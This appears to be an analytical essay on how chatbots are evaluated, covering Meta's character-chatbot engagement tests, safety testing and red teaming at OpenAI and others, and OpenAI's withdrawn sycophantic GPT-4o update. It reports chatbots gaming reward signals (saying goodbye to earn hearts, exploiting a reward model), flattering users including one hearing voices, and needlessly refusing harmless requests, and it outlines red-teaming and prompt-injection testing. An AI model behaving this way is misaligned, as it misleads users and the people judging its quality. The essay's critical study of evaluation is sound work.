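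This happens because the denominator of depth includes only active users. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the new version can influence which users are active. Dividing total engagement by all users in the group would avoid this problem. Reading breadth and depth together helps only partly, because breadth mixes the number of active users with how often they visit.

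Nie and colleagues also never define what counts as engagement. An appendix lists a user's "total sends" as an example of a total, so depth may be a count of messages. If so, a user who has to repeat a request three times adds more depth than one the character understands the first time.

### What the live tests found

The table shows the change in each measure for the eight released versions, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version higher than the previous one, on user conversations and on internal ones.

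| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
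| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Seven versions raised depth and seven raised breadth, but only six raised both, because version 8 slightly lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) made statistically significant gains on both measures. This is still a strong record, and the largest gains are far too big to attribute to chance.

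Pictures contributed to the gains, along with better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request. In a test against a text-only chatbot, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, which Meta considered the main reason for that version's gain.

If every lift had lasted and each version had replaced the one before, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. A week-long test can't show that the lifts lasted. Nie and colleagues include a steeply rising curve of cumulative engagement but caution that model updates don't explain all of the growth.

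### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the best reward-model score on user conversations of any release but the worst live result, probably because of over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training a chatbot against a fixed reward model almost always raises the chatbot's score, while people's actual preference for its answers rises only for a while and then often falls. The reward model learned people's tastes from a limited set of examples, so once the chatbot's answers differ enough from those examples, the score reflects the reward model's mistakes as much as the quality of the answers.

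The two win rates for version 12 fit this account. The reward model scored it above version 11 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. A generally better chatbot should have won on both. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the chatbot too closely to the user conversations behind the reward model. They also blamed a surge in emojis, though in their appendix a smaller share of answers contained emojis for version 12 (16.7%) than for version 10 (20.2%), perhaps because the appendix covers different conversations.

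The live evidence that version 12 reduced depth is limited. The fall could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5.6%, and it is one of 16 results in the table, so chance may have contributed. An influx of light users probably doesn't explain it, because breadth barely changed. The safest reading is that version 12 brought no improvement, although its score had predicted a large one.

Meta then decided that the reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the user and internal rates should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but by their own figures version 14 reached 68.1% on user conversations. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11, at 66.5%, had the second-largest gains on both measures. A strict 65% limit would therefore have stopped two of Meta's best versions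 along with its one failure, version 12. The gap between the two rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 percentage points compared with 11 for version 14, but almost any rule can be made to fit a single failure.

The reward model had some use. The correlation between its win rate on user conversations and the lift in breadth, calculated from the table, is 0.50 across all eight versions and 0.85 without version 12. Dropping a result after seeing it proves little, especially with only seven left, but the higher correlation is what one would expect if the score is a fair guide until the chatbot learns to exploit it.

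Retraining the reward model each cycle should reduce over-optimisation, but probably won't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of retraining, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but was still present after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Combining the preference data from all rounds, as Meta does when training its reward models, worked best. The simulated chatbot was less than a hundredth the size of Meta's, and the simulated preferences were simpler than those of millions of users, so the number of useful rounds may be quite different in practice.

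### How users' feedback misleads

Users supply far more feedback than annotators could, so training on it directly is tempting. Meta built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give an answer a thumbs-up. In a small study their verdicts largely matched those of the main reward model, and their scores rose from version 7 through version 12, so they would not have warned of version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues identify four biases in such signals:

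- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful question and give it to the final answer. The model learns to favour long answers over asking what the user means.
- Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying "thank you" or "have a good night", so the model learns to reward flattery.
- The proportion of positive feedback varies between uses, for instance between romantic role-play and making pictures. A model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
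- The user's mood in earlier messages influences the prediction too much, so an answer can get credit for what came before it.

For the character chatbots, Meta therefore uses these signals only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in training Meta AI, the company's general assistant, directly to earn hearts from users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, which happens to about one answer in 1,000. The reward model's average score worked very well as a test score. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users.

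The researchers then used the score as a training target, giving it a different weight in each of two new versions.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts as they leave, and answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye for no reason, and in one conversation it repeated its farewells while the user typed gibberish. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% rise amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though the same people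 send many of them.

Han and colleagues still recommend the heart score for screening new versions, provided other tests cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The experiment supports treating screening differently from training. A biased signal can predict well when the chatbot isn't being trained on it, but that evidence is much weaker once training begins, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the bias.

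### Checking the other claims

The character report's abstract presents better instruction-following as a success alongside engagement. On IFEval, a standard test with instructions that a program can check, the score rose from 59.2% for version 2 to 84.8% for version 7. But the Llama model Meta uses for comparison, which had no character training, scored 87.5%, so the improvement mostly recovered an ability the chatbot had lost early on. Other abilities stayed lower. On a test of short programming tasks, the Llama model scored 86.0%, version 7 scored 66.6%, and version 14 scored 55.8%. These losses show why Meta kept running tests unrelated to engagement, even though a companion may not need to write programs.

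The measured improvement in staying in character depends on the test set. In chats where staff and experts mildly provoked the characters, an LLM judge found that 26.6% of answers broke instructions in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, the rate fell from about 27% in the first version to about 16% in the last. The published figures for the provoked chats stop at version 8, so the smaller drop on the broader set may also reflect later versions losing some of the gain.

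The results for wrongful refusals on user conversations are even harder to interpret, because the text and the appendix give different figures. In the text, the rate falls from over 20% to under 5%, while the appendix gives 48.8% for version 9, 14.9% for version 14 and 20.4% for version 15. Both sets of figures show an improvement, but they can't come from the same test.

Some people who wrote in Hindi got answers in English, partly because the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi messages. Meta found this fault by examining failures in live traffic, and could not have identified the language from a lift measured across all users together. Extra training data raised the share of Hindi messages answered in the right language from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15.

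The report contains less checkable information about safety than about any other topic. It gives no rate of harmful answers for any version. Its one related measure, wrongful refusals, covers only excessive caution, so a chatbot that refused nothing would score perfectly. The measure offers little reassurance about the safety of these apps, which are popular with teenagers.

Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' well-being either, although the product is meant to provide "social value". *Living with AI Companions* linked continued use to lower well-being, so a seven-day test could easily miss such an effect even if it included a survey. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that tying AI chats to advertising would strengthen Meta's incentive to keep people talking.

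As of December 2026, nobody outside Meta appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the report. A replication would require the company's users, its conversations and its definition of engagement. But outsiders can compare the claims in the text with the figures for each version in the appendix, and this comparison reveals the discrepancies over the 65% limit and wrongful refusals.

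## Safety testing before a chatbot is released

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. The company hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, which by then had about 40 million users in China. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay was posting racist, sexist and xenophobic messages within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline.

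Before releasing Tay, Microsoft built a lot of filtering, ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions, according to its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the one that a coordinated group found on the first day. The stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", so they may have concentrated on people who wanted the conversation to go well. Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's good record about how a hostile crowd on Twitter would behave.

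Microsoft concluded that it couldn't foresee every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. On March 30, it accidentally put its chatbot Tay back on Twitter during testing and, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay posted about drugs. Developers still learn from misuse after release, but they now provoke much more of it beforehand by using people and programs to attack the chatbot.

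### From a written policy to a score

A safety test starts with a written policy that defines which answers are unacceptable. Without one, two graders could disagree on whether an answer about drug doses was medical information or dangerous advice. The policy can also depend on the user. OpenAI's is stricter for people under 18 on subjects including sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

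Developers then collect prompts for each category of harm. One of the 2026 system cards from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes separate tests for harmful requests, harmless requests, longer conversations, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections.

OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1, a voice model it released in July 2026, on both prompts from real use and invented ones. For both sets, it chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, since a small random sample would contain few of the rare failures that matter most. On the invented prompts about mental health, the new model scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the earlier voice mode. OpenAI warns that a model may perform differently on the two sets.

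### Needless refusals

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. Developers therefore also test their chatbots on harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, and count the refusals.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful requests. Version A of a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of these and needlessly refuses 0.5% of the rest. Version B gives a harmful answer to 3% but refuses only 0.1% of the rest.

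| | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 4,995 |
| Version B | 30 | 999 |

Choosing B means 20 more harmful answers but about 4,000 fewer needless refusals. That makes sense if the extra harmful answers are insults, but not if they are usable instructions for violence. Refusals can do harm too, for instance when someone who has swallowed the wrong medicine gets no help.

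Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings.

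### What happens when a model does badly

Developers also need a rule for deciding whether a bad result blocks the release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such rules for the most severe risks. It classifies models by how much they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example, and requires stronger safeguards above certain thresholds. Before letting staff use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also required it to pass tests of whether it stayed within the limits it was given.

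The published tables for everyday harms don't include a passing score. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on prompts about gore and forbidden sexual content. OpenAI still made it the new ChatGPT model for paying users, relying on a separate safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching them.

Other recent regressions led to similar repairs. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new models had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its claude.ai chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt is quick, but it may not help chatbots that other companies build on the same model, because those companies write their own instructions. In November, after tests showed that its GPT-6.2 models had become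 easier to manipulate, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, welcomed the plain reporting but noted that the change only partly solved the problem.

### Red teaming

Red teaming looks for failures that developers didn't expect and that fixed test prompts therefore miss. A tester tries to get a forbidden answer and adjusts the next attempt based on the chatbot's response. Testers may be staff, who know the system well, or outsiders, who are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. OpenAI used both for GPT-6 Astra and also trained language models to attack it. The company then turned successful attacks on older models into a regression test, which checks that a new version hasn't become vulnerable to them again.

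A model trained to resist known attacks may learn to resist only those. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed attack tests from an automated attacker it had not used in training. This is the same precaution as testing a reply-suggestion system on emails that were not in its training data.

The number of attempts matters as much as their quality. OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if the model gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, then

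share of successful defences = (1 − q)^n.

If each attempt to make a model misbehave has a 1% chance of success, the model has a 99% chance of withstanding one attempt but only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent attempts. Tay faced a crowd of users, so even a small weakness was likely to be found. Real attempts are not independent, because a good attacker learns from each failure, and repeating a method that cannot work does not raise the chance of success.

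Results for large numbers of attempts are also less reliable, because one false alarm by the grader in 100 attempts makes a successful defence look like a failure. OpenAI described its August results as directional rather than definitive because it was still changing the test.

Chatbots that read web pages and documents also face the risk of prompt injection, in which a third party writes text intended to redirect the chatbot. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which means the share that succeeded fell about 18-fold. A red team's failure to break a model is weaker evidence than a success, because it shows only that those testers found no way through with the time and methods they had.

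### Reading the scores

OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update covers the models that most ChatGPT users got by default at the time. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the company's October update, uses the same kinds of test. The table shows the August scores for challenging prompts drawn from real use. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, shown here in its June version, for Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it for everyone else.

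| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

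Each score is the share of answers in which an automated grader found nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. Luna's 0.990 for nonviolent wrongdoing means the grader found violations in about one answer in 100. That rate doesn't apply to ChatGPT answers in general, because OpenAI built the test around requests that its models had handled badly and ran the model without the product's filters. OpenAI used the lowest reasoning setting, which is the one most people use.

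A user's chance of getting through a conversation safely can be well below 99% even when a chatbot's safety score is 0.99. If every answer had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 answers would have a 39% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. The score also counts mild and dangerous lapses equally, and it treats a needless refusal as a pass.

High scores are easy to misread when comparing models. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the failures, as does moving from 0.80 to 0.90. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the failure rate, which is often clearer to compare. On gore, for instance, Sol failed 23.5% of the time and its predecessor 17.3%.

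Some of the differences in score come from very few answers. OpenAI's tables don't include the number of prompts, but the extremism scores of all six models in the full table fit a set of 53 prompts with three, four or five failures. If the set is that size, Sol failed on five prompts and the previous model on three, which would explain why OpenAI didn't find the drop from 0.943 to 0.906 statistically significant. The hate scores fit a set of 57 prompts. A model that fails on about 5% of prompts that difficult could still get a perfect score on a set of 57.

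### Users in distress

A message from someone in a mental health crisis may contain no forbidden request. The chatbot has to recognise the person's state and respond well, which is harder to define than refusing to help with a crime. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company tried to measure this for an update to GPT-5. OpenAI released the update on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

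OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad chatbot behaviour in three areas. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote model answers, rated the chatbot's answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI measured the update in three ways and didn't rely on real use alone, because conversations in these areas are rare.

| Area | Change in bad answers in real use | Change in bad answers as rated by clinicians | Good answers in the automated test |
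|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about −80% | −42% | 50% → 97% |

All nine results show an improvement, but the columns can't be compared directly. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline. In the automated test, bad answers about severe symptoms fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The gap may be because the earlier GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o at these conversations or because the automated grader was less strict than the clinicians, but the published figures don't show which.

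OpenAI also gives only the relative change in the clinicians' ratings, not how many bad answers remain, which matters more for a person in crisis. A 39% drop could mean that bad answers fell from 40 in 100 to about 24, or from 10 in 100 to about 6.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Two people who each rejected a random fifth of the answers would agree 68% of the time, and two who each rejected a random half would agree 50%. An automated score of 97% therefore means that the answers followed OpenAI's guides, not that 97% of them would satisfy any given psychiatrist.

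The test name "emotional reliance" can also be misleading. OpenAI checks whether the chatbot encourages an exclusive attachment, for instance by presenting itself as a replacement for friends, but not whether people become attached. A chatbot could respond well every time somebody says they prefer it to real people, and still be so pleasant and available that they see their friends less.

After the update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. It also began testing longer conversations, in which a model may start well but gradually go along with a dangerous idea. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. By August 2026, it was testing each new model in such conversations with simulated users.

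Scores from those simulations are for single answers, so they understate how many conversations contain at least one bad answer. If failures were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% score for self-harm would mean that 65% of ten-answer conversations contained at least one, compared with 29% for the previous model. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true shares lower, but OpenAI's table doesn't include those shares.

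Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations that don't look alarming on their own. OpenAI now has a safeguard that summarizes these signs and passes the summaries to the model. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that people had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. This shows that the safeguard doesn't spoil ordinary chats, but the comparison didn't test whether it helps in dangerous ones. The evidence on that comes from the GPT-6 Astra tests, which include conversations where a user's intention to harm themselves or others becomes clear only from context. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of them.

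### Users under 18

In August 2026, OpenAI published separate scores for how its model behaves with teenagers for the first time. The test checks whether the model follows stricter rules with them, such as avoiding romantic role-play and encouraging those who need support to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
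| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

OpenAI called this strong performance, though Sol still broke the rules in almost one in five answers to difficult prompts about eating disorders. The company also said that none of the differences from earlier models was statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the eating disorder scores. Two earlier versions scored 0.635 and 0.637, a gap so small that the test must have graded more than 300 answers. If those answers were to 300 separate prompts, the rise from 0.635 to Sol's 0.808 would be far too large to attribute to chance. The statement could be right if many of the answers were to the same few prompts, or OpenAI may have meant that nothing had become significantly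 worse. In September, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on Sol in all six categories, most of all on eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

These tests measure how the system responds when it has already identified the user as a teenager. In the product, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules only if it has been told the user's age or predicts it correctly, so a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules, even if the test scores are good.

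In autumn 2026, an outside group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, judged ChatGPT much more harshly, rating it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 prompts that testers tried before and after OpenAI introduced a special mode for teenagers in August. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some got worse in the new mode.

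The clearest failure was in the alerts that OpenAI had promised parents. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Conversations of up to an hour on other accounts also triggered none, and no alert arrived for any of more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. If each such conversation had a one-in-four chance of triggering an alert, 12 in a row would trigger none only about 3% of the time, so the true chance was probably lower, at least for new accounts.

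The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) describes as an advocacy group. The institute chose its own prompts and standards, and its overall rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. But it observed the missing alerts directly. OpenAI's published scores could not have revealed them, because they measure what the model writes, not whether the product then notifies a parent.

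### Meta's internal tests in court

Companies choose which safety results to publish, and the report on Meta's character chatbots doesn't include a rate of harmful answers. Some figures became public in February 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accuses Meta of failing to protect children. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University who testified as an expert for the state, presented the results of an internal red-team exercise dated June 2025. The chatbot broke Meta's rules in 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. McCoy told the court that he wouldn't want anyone under 18 exposed to some of these conversations.

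Meta replied that the results were for a product it had never launched, and that it had held the product back because of what the red team found. If so, the exercise served its purpose. The percentages come from deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail, so they don't show how often it would have failed in ordinary use. They also can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, which are based on different prompts and rules. But Meta's reply doesn't show how the characters already on Instagram and WhatsApp would have done in the same test. Meta had opened its character tool to the public in July 2024, almost a year before the exercise, and it suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026.

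The rules can also be wrong. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what its chatbots could write allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. A grader that followed the earlier text would have passed such conversations.

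## Deciding on a release when the tests disagree: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on stored data and in a live experiment, but some of the company's testers thought something was slightly off. It was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. On May 2, OpenAI explained how it had tested the update and why it had released it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Their account differs from the company's on an important point.

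### What each test showed

OpenAI's engineers try many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones and then evaluate the combined model. In April they built many candidate versions, and only the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went on to a live test. Employees came to call the winning version HH.

| Step | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April update |
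|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in long, free conversations with staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

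Four employees said users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to HH daily. Retention had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team by then.

OpenAI informally calls the hands-on tests "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk at length with each new version and judge whether it is helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec says models should not be sycophantic, and staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured sycophancy. Testing for it was already possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an outside review of the episode, lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used.

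The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal testing. But if the team was already discussing sycophancy, OpenAI could have checked for it before deciding whether to release the update.

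### How harmless changes can combine badly

OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, whose relative weights determine which answers the model learns to give. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

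Suppose the original signals put a frank answer 5 points ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs reward and a second change each move the balance 3 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 2 points ahead, so testing them separately reveals no problem. Together, they put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, and training makes the model more likely to give it. OpenAI did test the combined model, but without a measure of sycophancy it had little chance of detecting the switch.

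These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Nobody outside the company can check the explanation, but Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta makes it plausible, since training a chatbot to earn hearts made it less helpful. The system message that launched with the update may also have been a cause. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said it had "unintended behavior effects".

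### Four days from rollout to rollback

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly once everyone had the update:

- **Thursday, April 24:** The rollout began.
- **Friday, April 25:** The rollout was complete, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
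- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** The company published its first explanation.

The answers ranged from silly to dangerous. In an example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

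OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare failures of this kind could reach many people.

The rollback also left ChatGPT sycophantic, because it restored GG, the update from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

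Even a large A/B test can't show what is already wrong with the current version, because it only compares that version with a new one. If GG was the control, as seems likely, a test that measured sycophancy would have shown only how much HH added. A company that accepts a small increase with every release can end up with a very flattering chatbot without any one test showing a large increase. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

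### When a few doubts should outweigh the average

With hindsight, OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. But the decision was harder to make beforehand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers have disliked an update that turned out fine, because the company would have had no reason to publish an explanation.

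There are good reasons to trust the live experiment. It involves far more people than the hands-on tests, and they are using the chatbot for their own purposes. Testers may share tastes that most users don't, and after months of working on the chatbot's personality, they may dislike a change simply because it is different. It would also be impractical to let any one tester block a release. Suppose ten testers judge each update independently, and each wrongly objects to 10% of sound updates. At least one of them would then object to 65% of sound updates (1 − 0.9^10), and the company would hold those back.

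The case for trusting the testers is that they read the answers with the intended behaviour in mind, whereas the A/B test recorded whether people liked the answers and came back. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers more highly, so a sycophantic update should do well on those measures. The update's success in the A/B test was therefore not evidence against the testers' doubts.

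Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a fault in light of the evidence, makes this more precise. Suppose 2% of updates have a serious behaviour fault, each tester notices such a fault 40% of the time, and the company takes doubts seriously only if at least three of the ten testers have them. Three or more will object to 83% of faulty updates but only 7% of sound ones. If they do object, the probability of a fault is

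0.02 × 0.83 / (0.02 × 0.83 + 0.98 × 0.07) = 0.19.

What the A/B test adds to this depends on the kind of fault. Suppose 80% of sound updates do well with users.

| Kind of fault | Faulty updates that do well in the A/B test | Probability of a fault after a good A/B result |
|---|---|---|
| Users dislike it, such as rambling answers | 20% | 6% |
| Users don't notice it | 80% | 19% |
| Users like it, such as flattery | 90% | 21% |

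The good result is evidence that the model doesn't ramble, but it is also weak evidence that the model flatters users. Adding more users to the experiment wouldn't help detect flattery, because the problem is what the experiment measures.

Whether 19% is too high depends on the costs. If further testing would find the fault, the company should

hold the release if p × H > D,

where p is the probability of a fault, H is the harm of releasing a faulty version, and D is the cost of the delay. If the harm would be ten times the cost of waiting, the company should hold the release whenever p is above 10%. Here it would wait if the testers suspected flattery but go ahead if they suspected rambling.

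If a release is easy to roll back, that is a reason to go ahead with it, since it reduces H. But a rollback only helps with faults that somebody notices. Users complained about HH because its flattery was absurd. GG also flattered users, but mildly enough that OpenAI brought it back.

A company could turn this into a rule before it sees any results. For every live measure, it would write down which faults the measure could reveal. Testers would record their judgements before discussing them, so that they don't influence each other. If enough of them objected, they would have to describe the fault and give examples. If the live test could reveal that fault, the company would follow the live result. Otherwise, it would hold the release until it had tested for that fault.

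Such a test can be small. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 10% to 20% takes about 200 answers from each version, which a few people could read in a day or two. A doubt that testers can't put into words is harder to handle. The company could give them a fixed period to find examples, then release the update to a small share of users and monitor it closely. This would prevent a vague objection from blocking a release indefinitely, and would stop the company from dismissing the objection on the day it wants to launch.

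### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI came part of the way to such a rule. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to:

- add sycophancy to its release tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates early
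- improve its A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In its first statement, it had also said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

OpenAI didn't say how strong a doubt would have to be to stop a release, or who would decide. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the April update and what threshold the update had needed to meet. Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify the corrections.

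### Whether the changes lasted

The clearest sign of improvement came in August 2025, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a sycophancy measure where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and GPT-5's slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. So OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy both offline and on live users, which it hadn't done in April.

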